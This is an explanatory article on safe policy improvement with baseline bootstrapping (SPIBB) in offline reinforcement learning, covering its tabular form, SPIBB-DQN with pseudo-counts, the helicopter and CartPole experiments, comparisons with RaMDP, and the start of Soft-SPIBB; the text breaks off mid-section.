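# Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping in deep reinforcement learning: pseudo-counts, uncertainty estimates and lost guarantees

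## What is baseline bootstrapping, and why does it need counts?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to make decisions. Safe policy improvement is the problem of taking a working decision rule and a fixed record of what happened while it ran, and computing from that record a new rule that, with high probability, performs no worse. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) changes the old rule only where the record holds enough examples, and copies it everywhere else. The original version counts the examples to decide whether there are enough. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced the method for settings where a bad update does lasting harm, such as software on many devices that nobody can patch quickly, or crop management and clinical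 tests, whose outcomes take years to judge.

### The decision problem and the dataset

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent picks an action $a$ in the current state $x$ and receives a reward $r$. The environment then moves to a next state $x'$ with probability $P(x'|x,a)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|x)$ of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36 per cent of its value.

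The Q-value $Q^\pi(x,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $x$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Q-values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each pair to the values of the pairs that may follow it:

$$Q^\pi(x,a) = R(x,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x'|x,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|x')\, Q^\pi(x',a')$$

The performance of a policy $\pi$ in an MDP $M$, written $\rho(\pi, M)$, is its expected return from the starting state. If $P$ and the mean reward $R$ are known, policy iteration finds the best policy by computing the Q-values of the current policy, moving the probability in every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeating until nothing changes.

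In offline (or batch) reinforcement learning, the environment's transition probabilities and rewards are unknown, and the agent cannot interact with the environment to learn them. It has only a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded transitions $(x, a, r, x')$. SPIBB also assumes access to the baseline policy $\pi_b$ that it aims to improve, which normally collected the data. The obvious approach is to fit a model $\hat{M}$ to the dataset, estimating $\hat{P}(x'|x,a)$ as the share of recorded visits to $(x,a)$ that led to $x'$, and then run policy iteration in $\hat{M}$ as though it were the real environment. Laroche and colleagues call this Basic RL.

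### Why rarely tried actions look good

Laroche and colleagues tested Basic RL on a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 only on reaching the top right corner. It can try to move up, down, left or right, but it goes in the intended direction only 75 per cent of the time, in the opposite direction 5 per cent, and to each side 10 per cent. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the baseline's performance of 0.4 is equivalent to reaching the goal in roughly eighteen steps, and the best possible policy's 0.6 to reaching it in roughly ten. They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trajectories with the baseline, trained a policy on each, measured its true performance, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times.

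Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but it stayed well short of the optimum and did not improve steadily as the datasets grew. It fairly often produced a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from a very large dataset, which is surprising in a problem with only 100 state-action pairs. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to the baseline taking some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contains certain state-action pairs only once or twice.

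Suppose the dataset records "down" only once from some square, and that time the agent slipped upwards, towards the goal. The fitted model then gives "down" a 100 per cent chance of moving the agent up, while the well-sampled "up" has an estimated success rate near 75 per cent. Policy iteration therefore picks "down", and in the real grid the agent moves away from the goal three times out of four. Such a slip has only a 5 per cent chance for any one state-action pair, but with twenty such pairs, each recorded once, the chance of at least one is about 64 per cent. Errors in the other direction do much less harm, because policy iteration picks the action with the highest estimated value and so merely passes over a good action that turned out badly on its one recorded try.

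This probably also explains why more data had an uneven effect. In these experiments, a pair with no visits started from the lowest possible value, so Basic RL avoided it. With more trajectories, the same pair is visited once, and its estimated value may then be very high.

A variant of the experiment supports the diagnosis. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a uniformly random policy, which tries every action equally often, the uneven behaviour disappeared and Basic RL became safe at 100 trajectories.

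An average over runs hides failures of this sort, so they also report the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The X%-CVaR is the mean performance over the worst X per cent of runs, where a run is one random dataset and the policy trained on it. With 100,000 runs, the 1%-CVaR averages the worst 1,000. It therefore measures the risk of drawing an unlucky dataset, which a user faces when they have one dataset and will deploy one policy.

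### Copying the baseline on rare pairs

One remedy is to require enough visits to every state-action pair. Building on a result from Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Laroche and colleagues note that Basic RL is then safe, up to a chosen slack. The guarantee is lost if even one pair has too few visits. The condition is hard to meet because, as Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) point out in *More for Less*, it requires a large dataset that covers the entire model well. A baseline that rarely takes some action will not produce such a dataset.

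SPIBB lets the condition fail on some pairs and restricts the policy there. Write $N_\mathcal{D}(x,a)$ for the number of times the pair $(x,a)$ occurs in the dataset, and choose a threshold $N_\wedge$. The bootstrapped set holds the pairs that fall below it:

$$\mathfrak{B} = \{(x,a) : N_\mathcal{D}(x,a) < N_\wedge\}$$

The main algorithm, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, runs policy iteration in the fitted model, but for every pair in $\mathfrak{B}$ the new policy must take the action with exactly the baseline's probability, $\pi(a|x) = \pi_b(a|x)$. The probability the baseline gave to the other actions in that state all goes to whichever of them has the highest Q-value. If every action in a state is rare, the new policy is the same as the baseline there. The algorithm reduces to Basic RL when $N_\wedge = 0$ and reproduces the baseline everywhere when $N_\wedge$ is very large.

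The variant $\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB loosens the constraint to $\pi(a|x) \leq \pi_b(a|x)$ on the bootstrapped set. It may take a rare action less often than the baseline does, but never more often. Laroche and colleagues work through an update in a single state with four actions, two of them rare:

| Action | Estimated Q-value | Baseline | In bootstrapped set? | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | $\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB |
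|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| $a_4$ | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Basic RL would put all its probability on $a_4$, which has the highest estimated Q-value but too few visits to support it. Both SPIBB rules hold $a_4$ at 0.2. For $a_1$, which is also rare but has a low estimate, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB keeps the probability at 0.1, while $\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB reduces it to zero. The average estimated Q-value for this state is 2.6 under the baseline, 3.0 under $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, 3.2 under $\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB and 4 under Basic RL. The SPIBB rules accept a lower estimated value than Basic RL because the estimate for $a_4$ may be too high.

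In baseline bootstrapping, "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline's action probabilities, and the bootstrapped set is the set of state-action pairs where that happens. The word has two other meanings in the same literature. In temporal-difference learning, it means updating one value estimate from other value estimates, which aggravates the problem of rare actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors at weakly represented actions enter the Bellman updates and can spread to other estimates. In statistics, bootstrapping means resampling a dataset many times to see how much an estimate varies, whereas baseline bootstrapping involves no resampling.

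### What the theorem guarantees

Only $\Pi_b$-SPIBB carries an improvement theorem. Let $M^*$ be the true environment and $\pi$ the policy the algorithm returns. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\rho(\pi, M^*) \;\geq\; \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta,$$

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}} \;-\; \big(\rho(\pi,\hat{M}) - \rho(\pi_b,\hat{M})\big), \qquad L = (|\mathcal{X}|+1)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}$$

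Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $V_{max}$ bounds the size of the return. The user chooses $\delta$, the accepted chance that the inequality fails. The slack $\zeta$ is the largest loss against the baseline that the theorem allows. Its first term is an allowance for errors in the fitted model, which halves when $N_\wedge$ quadruples. The formula then subtracts the gain over the baseline that the fitted model predicts, so a large predicted gain can offset the allowance. Raising $N_\wedge$ shrinks the allowance, but it also puts more pairs in the bootstrapped set and leaves less room for gain. In practice, people usually fix $N_\wedge$ by hand and compute $\zeta$ afterwards (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025, *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*). The result holds for finite MDPs with data from the baseline, and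 the bound is often too loose to be informative.

"Safe" here means safe relative to a baseline policy. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the method assumes this baseline is already safe, and that with a positive slack the new policy need not improve on it. If the baseline sometimes drives into a wall, a policy that does so equally often satisfies the theorem.

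$\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB has no such guarantee, because it drops rare actions using estimates that the threshold marks as unreliable. Yet it did better on the grid, both on average and in the worst 1 per cent of runs. Laroche and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the data. A baseline that is better than chance tends to avoid bad actions, so an action that is rare in its data is more likely to be a poor one, and dropping it usually helps. This explanation did not apply to data from the random policy, where $\Pi_b$-SPIBB did slightly better.

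### Penalising rare pairs instead

Counts can also enter through the reward. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, divide the field along this line: some algorithms lower the value of uncertain actions, and others, SPIBB among them, restrict the policies that learning may produce. The simplest of the value-lowering kind is the reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), which solves the fitted model after subtracting a penalty from each reward:

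$$\tilde{R}(x,a) = \hat{R}(x,a) - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N_\mathcal{D}(x,a)}}$$

Petrik and colleagues proved a version of RaMDP safe, but their proof requires a penalty derived from the worst-case model error. It also requires the algorithm to return the baseline unless the new policy's penalised performance beats the most optimistic estimate of the baseline's performance. On the grid, where the whole reward is 1, Laroche and colleagues calculated a theoretical penalty of about $100/\sqrt{N_\mathcal{D}(x,a)}$. A state-action pair would need 10,000 visits before its penalty fell to 1. The new policy failed the test every time, so Laroche and colleagues dropped the test and tuned $\kappa$ by hand.

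The value that worked was 0.003, more than 30,000 times smaller than the theory requires. At 0.002 and below, RaMDP behaved like Basic RL. At 0.004 and above, its policies avoided the goal, where data were scarce. Laroche and colleagues call RaMDP "not theoretically grounded" in their conference slides, which is fair for the tuned version but less so for the original.

The failure at high $\kappa$ shows how penalising differs from copying the baseline. A penalty pushes the policy away from regions with little data even when the baseline passes through them to reach the reward, whereas SPIBB copies the baseline there.

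RaMDP at its best setting matched $\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB in mean performance on the grid, but it had catastrophic runs on small datasets, as measured by 1%-CVaR. $\Pi_{\leq b}$-SPIBB stayed above the baseline. $\Pi_b$-SPIBB did slightly worse and was not quite safe at low thresholds on datasets of ten trajectories. With $N_\wedge = 20$, both SPIBB algorithms were safe and still came close to the optimum on large datasets.

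On randomly generated MDPs with a poor baseline, Basic RL and RaMDP had the best mean performance and safety, while SPIBB was too conservative on small datasets. SPIBB's caution helped when the baseline was already close to optimal and a bad policy change could lose much of that performance. Every other algorithm in the comparison was unsafe in that setting, as measured by the 1%-CVaR.

### When states never repeat

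Counts are useful only if the agent returns to the same states, as it constantly does on a grid of 25 squares. Laroche and colleagues also used a simulated helicopter whose state consists of four real numbers, two for position and two for velocity, with random noise added to each at every step. Two recorded states are almost never identical, so the count $N_\mathcal{D}(x,a)$ is 1 for a state-action pair in the dataset and 0 for every other pair, including nearly all those the new policy will encounter.

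With a threshold of 2 or more, the bootstrapped set covers the entire state space, and SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged. With a threshold of 1, SPIBB can depart from the baseline only on the recorded pairs, each visited once, in states the agent will almost certainly never see again. RaMDP does no better, because its penalty is the same for every recorded pair and undefined for the rest. According to Engelen and colleagues, most methods that guarantee improvement still rely on discrete environments. For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count, which also reflects visits to nearby states, but the theorem above does not cover pseudo-counts.

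## How does SPIBB-DQN work, and what did its experiments show?

The SPIBB algorithms described so far keep a separate Q-value for every state-action pair, so they cannot handle the helicopter task even with pseudo-counts. In SPIBB-DQN, Laroche and colleagues estimate the Q-values with a neural network instead, but keep the same rule for changing the policy.

### DQN on a fixed dataset

SPIBB-DQN is a modification of the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that Mnih and colleagues developed for Atari video games. The network takes a state as input and outputs one estimated Q-value for each action. In the usual online setting, the agent plays, stores its transitions in a memory, and trains the network on small random samples from that memory. For each sampled transition $(x_j, a_j, r_j, x'_j)$, DQN computes a target:

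$$y_j^{\text{DQN}} = r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x'_j, a')$$

It then adjusts the network's weights to move the estimate for $(x_j, a_j)$ towards the target, which is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. DQN is called model-free because it does not estimate the transition probabilities. Basic RL and the SPIBB algorithms of the previous section are model-based, because they first fit the model $\hat{M}$ and then plan in it.

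To run DQN offline, Laroche and colleagues replaced its replay memory with the fixed dataset and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. *SPIBB-DQN*, a short companion paper by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, points out that an online agent whose policy favours a poor action will soon take it and correct its estimate of the action's value. Offline training provides no new outcomes to make that correction, so if the network overestimates an action, the maximum in the target keeps selecting that action and passes the error back to earlier states.

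The implementation includes two standard techniques that make DQN more stable. A target network, an older copy of the main network, supplies the values in the target, so the target does not shift after every update. Double-DQN uses one network to pick the best next action and the other to estimate its value, which reduces the upward bias from taking the maximum of several noisy estimates. Neither technique identifies which estimates have enough data behind them.

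### The SPIBB-DQN target

SPIBB-DQN changes the target. DQN assumes that the agent will take the best-looking action in the next state, whereas SPIBB-DQN assumes that it will follow the best policy SPIBB allows. Write $\Pi_b$ for the set of policies that match the baseline on every pair in the bootstrapped set $\mathfrak{B}$. The target is then:

$$y_j = r_j + \gamma \max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|x'_j)\, Q(x'_j, a')$$

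No search over policies is necessary to find this maximum. The constraint fixes the probability of each rare action at $\pi_b(a'|x'_j)$. The well-sampled actions share the remaining probability, and their weighted average is highest when all of it goes to the action with the highest Q-value. Write $\mathcal{R}_j$ for the rare actions in $x'_j$, $\mathcal{W}_j$ for the well-sampled ones, and $p_j$ for the total probability that the baseline gives to $\mathcal{W}_j$. The target then splits into three terms:

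$$y_j = r_j \;+\; \gamma \sum_{a \in \mathcal{R}_j} \pi_b(a|x'_j)\, Q(x'_j,a) \;+\; \gamma\, p_j \max_{a \in \mathcal{W}_j} Q(x'_j,a)$$

The first term is the reward in the recorded transition. The second is the sum of the rare actions' values, each weighted by the baseline's probability of taking that action. The third is the value of the best well-sampled action, weighted by the baseline's total probability of taking any well-sampled action. If every action in the next state is rare, the third term is zero, and the target uses the average action value under the baseline.

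The threshold applies to the actions available in the next state $x'_j$, and the pseudo-count only limits which of them the maximum may choose. In the formula, every transition produces an update, even if its recorded pair $(x_j, a_j)$ is rare. Laroche and Tachet des Combes summarise their method as applying the Bellman update only in pairs with enough samples, which could be misread as discarding rare transitions.

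### One state worked through

Suppose a recorded transition has zero reward and leads to a state with four actions. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $N_\wedge = 5$, so an action is rare if its pseudo-count is below 5. The last three columns give the action probabilities each rule uses to compute the target.

| Action | Baseline | Pseudo-count | Estimated Q-value | SPIBB-DQN | $\Pi_{\leq b}$ rule | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
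| $a_1$ | 0.4 | 50 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.3 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0.2 | 3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

DQN uses the highest Q-value, which belongs to $a_3$, so its target is $0.9 \times 4.0 = 3.6$. In SPIBB-DQN, $a_3$ and $a_4$ are rare and keep their baseline probabilities, and together they contribute $0.2 \times 4.0 + 0.1 \times (-2.0) = 0.6$. The remaining probability of 0.7 goes to $a_2$, the better of the two well-sampled actions, and contributes $0.7 \times 1.5 = 1.05$. The target is $0.9 \times (0.6 + 1.05) = 1.485$. This is modestly higher than the 1.305 from following the baseline in this state, entirely because SPIBB-DQN moves probability from $a_1$ to $a_2$.

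If the true value of $a_3$ is 1.0 and the estimate of 4.0 comes from three lucky transitions, DQN chooses an action worth 0.9 after discounting and records it as 3.6, an error of 2.7. The same mistake raises the SPIBB-DQN target by only $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 3.0 = 0.54$, because $a_3$ has a weight of 0.2. SPIBB-DQN keeps unreliable Q-values in the target but limits their weight to the baseline's probability, which is usually small for an action that is rare in the baseline's data.

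The looser $\Pi_{\leq b}$ rule would keep $a_3$ at 0.2 but drop $a_4$, whose estimate is low, and give the freed 0.1 to $a_2$. The target rises to $0.9 \times (0.8 + 1.2) = 1.8$. That increase depends on trusting the estimate of −2.0 for $a_4$, which is based on only half a visit. The deep-learning experiments used the stricter $\Pi_b$ rule. The public code, which the GitHub user rems75 hosts as *SPIBB-DQN*, offers $\Pi_b$, plain DQN, RaMDP and a version with a softer constraint (Soft-SPIBB-DQN), but not $\Pi_{\leq b}$.

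The example also shows how the threshold affects the target. With $N_\wedge = 0$, no action is rare, the second term disappears, and the target is DQN's 3.6. As $N_\wedge$ tends to infinity, every action becomes rare and the target is the baseline's 1.305. In this state, a threshold just above 12 already gives the baseline's target, because every action except $a_1$ is then rare and keeps its baseline probability, so $a_1$ must keep its own too. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applies SPIBB-DQN to mobile-network antennas, describes the choice of threshold as a compromise: it must be large enough for safety but small enough to allow improvement.

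Between the limits, the target changes in jumps. At $N_\wedge = 3$, action $a_3$ counts as well sampled and the target is 3.06, but at a threshold slightly above 3 the target falls to 1.485. With whole-number counts in a table, a user can at least see how many state-action pairs lie near the threshold. Pseudo-counts vary continuously, so a small change in the similarity measure can move an action across the threshold and roughly double the target.

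### Equivalence with the model-based algorithm

Laroche and colleagues proved that, in a finite problem with exact counts, the SPIBB-DQN target has a single fixed point, meaning one set of Q-values that further updates leave unchanged. These are the Q-values of the policy that model-based $\Pi_b$-SPIBB finds, so learning without a model has the same solution in this setting.

The proof averages the targets over all recorded visits to a pair $(x,a)$. The average of the rewards is $\hat{R}(x,a)$, the mean reward in the fitted model $\hat{M}$. Each next state $x'$ is weighted by the fraction of those visits that led to it, which is $\hat{P}(x'|x,a)$. The averaged target is therefore the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in $\hat{M}$, with the policy restricted to $\Pi_b$. A table of Q-values trained on individual transitions converges to the same solution as policy iteration in the model,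 so the improvement theorem for $\Pi_b$-SPIBB applies to it.

The averaging argument applies only to state-action pairs visited at least once. The proof leaves the Q-value of an unvisited pair undefined, but the second term of the target still uses that value if the baseline takes the action with nonzero probability. A table would return whatever initial value the programmer chose, while a neural network extrapolates from other states and actions, and the result may be sensible or badly wrong.

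The argument also fails with a network for pairs that do occur. The proof treats each pair's Q-value as a separate number that can settle at its own average, but all of a network's outputs share the same weights, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. The equivalence theorem shows that the target is correct, but not how close a network will come to satisfying it.

### Training the network and running the policy

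For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues used a small network with three hidden layers of 32, 128 and 32 neurons and one output for each of the nine actions. They trained it for 2,000 passes over the dataset in batches of 32 transitions, using RMSProp, a common variant of gradient descent. The learning rate started at 0.01 and fell during training. They report that the networks had fully converged by the end.

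Running the policy that SPIBB-DQN produces requires the baseline and the dataset as well as the trained network. In each new state, the agent must compute a pseudo-count for every action before it can apply the SPIBB rule. The experiments used a distance-based pseudo-count, which adds up the similarity between the current state and recorded states where the agent took the same action, so the agent has to search the dataset at every step.

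Laroche and colleagues give the cost on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, for a dataset of 10,000 transitions:

| Step | Time | Growth with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the dataset | 5 seconds | linear |
| Computing the pseudo-counts | about 20 minutes | quadratic |
| Training for 2,000 passes | about 25 minutes | linear |
| Evaluating the policy | 15 minutes | linear |

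One run takes about an hour. The obstacle to larger datasets is computing the pseudo-counts, which would take about a hundred times as long, or more than thirty hours, for a dataset ten times the size. However, the counts only need to be computed once per dataset and can be reused across training runs.

### The helicopter task

The helicopter flies in a unit square. Its state has four features, two positions between 0 and 1 and two velocities between −1 and 1. It starts at a random point in the bottom left ninth of the square with a random velocity. At each time step the agent chooses backward, no or forward thrust along each of the two axes, which makes nine actions.

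The noise is large compared with the agent's control. One step of full thrust changes the velocity by 0.1, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on the velocity and 0.025 on the position.

The reward is zero until the episode ends. If either velocity leaves its permitted range, the motor melts and the reward is −1. If the helicopter leaves the square, the reward depends on its distance $d$ from the top right corner:

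$$r = \min\left(10,\ \max\left(-1,\ \tfrac{1}{d} - 4\right)\right)$$

Leaving at a distance of 0.25 gives a reward of 0, and leaving at a distance of a third of the square's width or more gives −1. The maximum reward of 10 requires a distance of about 0.07 or less. Training used a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, but Laroche and colleagues report the undiscounted final reward.

The baseline comes from a DQN trained online in the simulator and stopped before it had fully converged. A softmax converts the DQN's Q-values into action probabilities. Actions with higher Q-values get more probability, but every action gets some. The baseline is therefore competent but leaves room for improvement, and its data contain some actions only rarely. Basic RL failed on the grid under these conditions.

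Laroche and colleagues generated 20 datasets of each size (10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions). They trained 15 networks on each dataset for every value of $N_\wedge$, which gives 300 runs per setting. The 15 runs on one dataset differ in the network's initial weights and the order of the training samples.

Plain DQN performed far worse than the baseline on average, and its 10%-CVaR, the mean of the worst 30 runs, was −1, the worst possible score. SPIBB-DQN improved on the baseline's mean performance at every threshold from $N_\wedge = 1$ upwards. From $N_\wedge = 8$ upwards, its 10%-CVaR was also better than the baseline's. The baseline has a CVaR even though it is a fixed policy, because each test lasts a limited number of steps and its score varies by chance. The same evaluation error affects the trained policies, so their CVaR reflects both bad policies and bad luck in testing.

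In a preliminary experiment on a single dataset of 10,000 transitions, DQN produced very different Q-networks and policies depending on the random seed, while SPIBB-DQN was stable from $N_\wedge = 4$. The risk of deploying an offline DQN therefore comes from the training run as well as the draw of the dataset, and the SPIBB constraint reduced the risk from both.

Laroche and colleagues also varied the noise, keeping the same baseline policy and generating new datasets of 10,000 transitions at each noise level. With less noise, the baseline performed better and was harder to improve, so the advantage of SPIBB-DQN shrank. With more noise, no policy could aim accurately at the corner, but SPIBB-DQN still improved on the baseline safely at both thresholds they tried, 5 and 10. They conclude that SPIBB mainly helps with randomness in the environment. This fits the tabular explanation, in which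 one lucky outcome makes a rare action look good. But plain DQN also did very badly in this experiment, even at reduced noise, which suggests that lucky outcomes are not the only cause of its failure. Even without noise, a network's value estimate can be wrong for an action that does not appear in the data for similar states.

### Why the reported numbers differ

The published mean results for plain DQN on the helicopter task differ. Laroche and Tachet des Combes report −0.5, averaged over 20 datasets of 10,000 transitions. Laroche and colleagues give 0.22 in the conference slides for the original paper, under the heading "improved results". *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) also reports 0.22, for datasets of 10,000 transitions.

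Results vary a great deal between datasets. DQN averaged 1.7 on the dataset in the preliminary experiment, so another draw of 20 datasets could explain some of the gap. The code had also moved from Keras to PyTorch, and the later tests ran for 1,000 steps instead of 10,000. A change in the pseudo-counts cannot explain the gap, because plain DQN does not use them. Neither figure is close to the baseline's mean of about 2.3, so the disagreement does not change the ranking of DQN and SPIBB-DQN.

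The results for RaMDP changed far more. Its DQN form lowers each recorded reward by the same penalty formula as on the grid, but uses the pseudo-count instead of the count. Laroche and colleagues first tried values of $\kappa$ from 0.001 to 0.1 "without any success". Laroche and Tachet des Combes extended the search up to $\kappa = 1{,}000$, with 75 runs per value. RaMDP did slightly better than DQN but stayed far below the baseline throughout.

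Nadjahi and colleagues then obtained much better results for RaMDP on the larger datasets. In their runs, the baseline had a mean of 2.30 and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59. The table gives each algorithm's mean and 10%-CVaR, in that order and separated by a slash, at its best setting. Plain DQN had a 10%-CVaR of −1 at every dataset size, so its column gives only the mean.

| Transitions | SPIBB-DQN | RaMDP | DQN (mean only) |
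|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 / 1.91 | not reported | −0.91 |
| 3,000 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 0.85 / −0.70 | −0.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.21 / 1.65 | 0.22 |

At 10,000 transitions, RaMDP comfortably beats the baseline on average and comes close to SPIBB-DQN, but it is weaker in its worst runs and on smaller datasets. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) found further support for this in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, where they repeated the helicopter task with 1,000 datasets for each algorithm. At 10,000 transitions, 99.2 per cent of the SPIBB-DQN policies and 87.6 per cent of the RaMDP policies performed better than the baseline's average. At 3,000 transitions, the shares were 92.8 per cent and 0.6 per cent. Plain DQN, in its Double-DQN form, had a mean of 0.25 on the larger datasets, so the earlier 0.22 is unlikely to have been due to chance.

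Simão and colleagues used $\kappa = 1$ at the larger dataset size, which is within the range that had failed before. None of these papers explains the reversal. The original claim that RaMDP fails on the helicopter therefore needs qualifying. RaMDP fails when data are scarce, and with more data it still produces more bad policies than SPIBB-DQN.

RaMDP's formula may explain why small datasets hurt it. The penalty applies to the recorded pair $(x_j,a_j)$, but the target takes the maximum over every action in the next state. The action with the highest estimated value there may never appear in the dataset in similar states, and then no training example penalises it. SPIBB-DQN checks the next action's pseudo-count before including it in the maximum. A penalty at every step may also favour short episodes, and the helicopter can end an episode quickly by exceeding its speed limit, which loses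 only 1 unit of reward.

### CartPole with random actions

The second task was CartPole, a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. Laroche and Tachet des Combes again made the baseline by applying a softmax to the Q-values of a trained network. They then made the task harder by having the environment act at random half the time.

With this noise, the baseline scored about 78. On datasets of 10,000 transitions, SPIBB-DQN scored over 90 and, according to Laroche and Tachet des Combes, remained safe. Plain DQN averaged 33, less than half the baseline's score, with a 10%-CVaR of 13. As in the helicopter experiment, SPIBB-DQN moderately improved on the baseline, while DQN trained on the same data did much worse.

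They also tried Pendulum, another standard control task, but report only "marginal improvements" without giving figures. The successes on CartPole and the helicopter therefore come from a slightly larger set of trials.

### What two small tasks can show

Both tasks have few state features, and a simple distance between states is meaningful in both. Two helicopters at nearly the same position and velocity will respond to a thrust in nearly the same way, so data from one are informative about the other. Laroche and colleagues chose the tasks partly for this reason, because they wanted to repeat each experiment many times without the more elaborate pseudo-count methods, which Laroche and Tachet des Combes call "costly and often finicky".

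The experiments therefore test the SPIBB target more than the counting method. They provide good evidence that, given a reasonable measure of how much data supports each action, the SPIBB constraint can turn offline DQN from reliably harmful to mostly beneficial. The later runs with 1,000 datasets strengthen this evidence considerably, because the original 300 runs per setting came from only 20 datasets, and two or three unlucky datasets could have produced most of the worst 30 runs. The experiments do not show that such a measure is available for camera images, where two images can differ in many pixels but call for the same action, or differ in only a few and call for opposite actions.

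A user with a real dataset would also have to choose $N_\wedge$ without the simulator, whereas Laroche and colleagues could train policies at many thresholds and measure their true performance. This is less of a problem than it was for RaMDP on the grid, where only one setting of $\kappa$ worked well, because a wide range of thresholds improved mean performance on the helicopter task. Safety in the worst runs was more sensitive to the threshold, since it required $N_\wedge \geq 8$ in the original experiments, and later work with the same task used thresholds of 1 to 3. The meaning of a threshold depends on the pseudo-count it applies to, so none of these values transfers directly to another problem.

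The experiments also compared SPIBB-DQN with only two other algorithms, plain DQN and RaMDP. Plain DQN was not designed for fixed data, and RaMDP was the only other batch algorithm that Laroche and Tachet des Combes thought would be straightforward to extend to neural networks. SPIBB-DQN beat both, which shows that the constraint helps, but not whether another way of restricting the policy would help more.

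Laroche and Tachet des Combes left tasks with pixel states, such as Atari games, to future work, and noted that these would require adapting existing pseudo-count techniques to fixed datasets. Simão and colleagues judged the techniques then available not robust enough for a pessimistic algorithm, which needs to recognise uncertainty wherever it occurs. Researchers had developed them to encourage exploration, where overlooking some unfamiliar states does little harm.

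## What happens with a softer constraint, an estimated baseline or a practical task?

SPIBB-DQN sorts actions into rare and well-sampled ones, and it needs the baseline's exact action probabilities to handle the rare ones. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the sorting with a graded limit on how far the policy may move from the baseline, and Simão and colleagues estimated the baseline's probabilities from the dataset. A team from Ericsson and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology tried the original algorithm on a practical problem, adjusting the tilt of mobile-network antennas.

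### A budget for each state

Soft-SPIBB has no hard threshold. It gives every state a budget $\epsilon$ for changing the policy. In each state $x$, the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\big|\pi(a|x) - \pi_b(a|x)\big| \leq \epsilon$$

The error $e(x,a)$ is larger when the data contain less information about the state-action pair. Changing the probability of a poorly sampled action therefore uses up more of the budget than making the same change to a well-sampled one. A budget of zero reproduces the baseline, and an unlimited budget gives plain DQN.

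Hard SPIBB is a special case in which the error is infinite for rare pairs and $\epsilon/2$ for all others. The absolute changes in action probabilities in one state add up to at most 2, so an error of $\epsilon/2$ leaves the well-sampled actions unrestricted.

In finite problems, the error comes from a statistical bound that shrinks with the square root of the count and grows with the number of states. The helicopter task has infinitely many states, so Nadjahi and colleagues kept only the dependence on the count:

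$$e(x,a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{N}_\mathcal{D}(x,a)}}$$

Here $\tilde{N}_\mathcal{D}(x,a)$ is the pseudo-count. Each recorded use of action $a$ adds 1 to it if the recorded state is identical to $x$, and this contribution falls linearly to 0 as the distance between the two states increases to 0.2. Quadrupling the pseudo-count halves the error. The simplified formula still ranks actions by how much data they have, but $\epsilon$ no longer corresponds to a stated confidence level, so the user has to tune it.

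The training target is the recorded reward plus the discounted average Q-value in the next state under the best policy the budget allows there. A linear program can find that policy exactly, but solving one for every next state in every training batch would take too long. Nadjahi and colleagues therefore used an approximate method, Approx-Soft-SPIBB-DQN, on the helicopter task.

### Moving probability step by step

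The approximate method takes probability from the action with the lowest Q-value, $a^-$, and gives it to the action with the largest gain per unit of error:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_a \frac{Q(x,a) - Q(x,a^-)}{e(x,a)}$$

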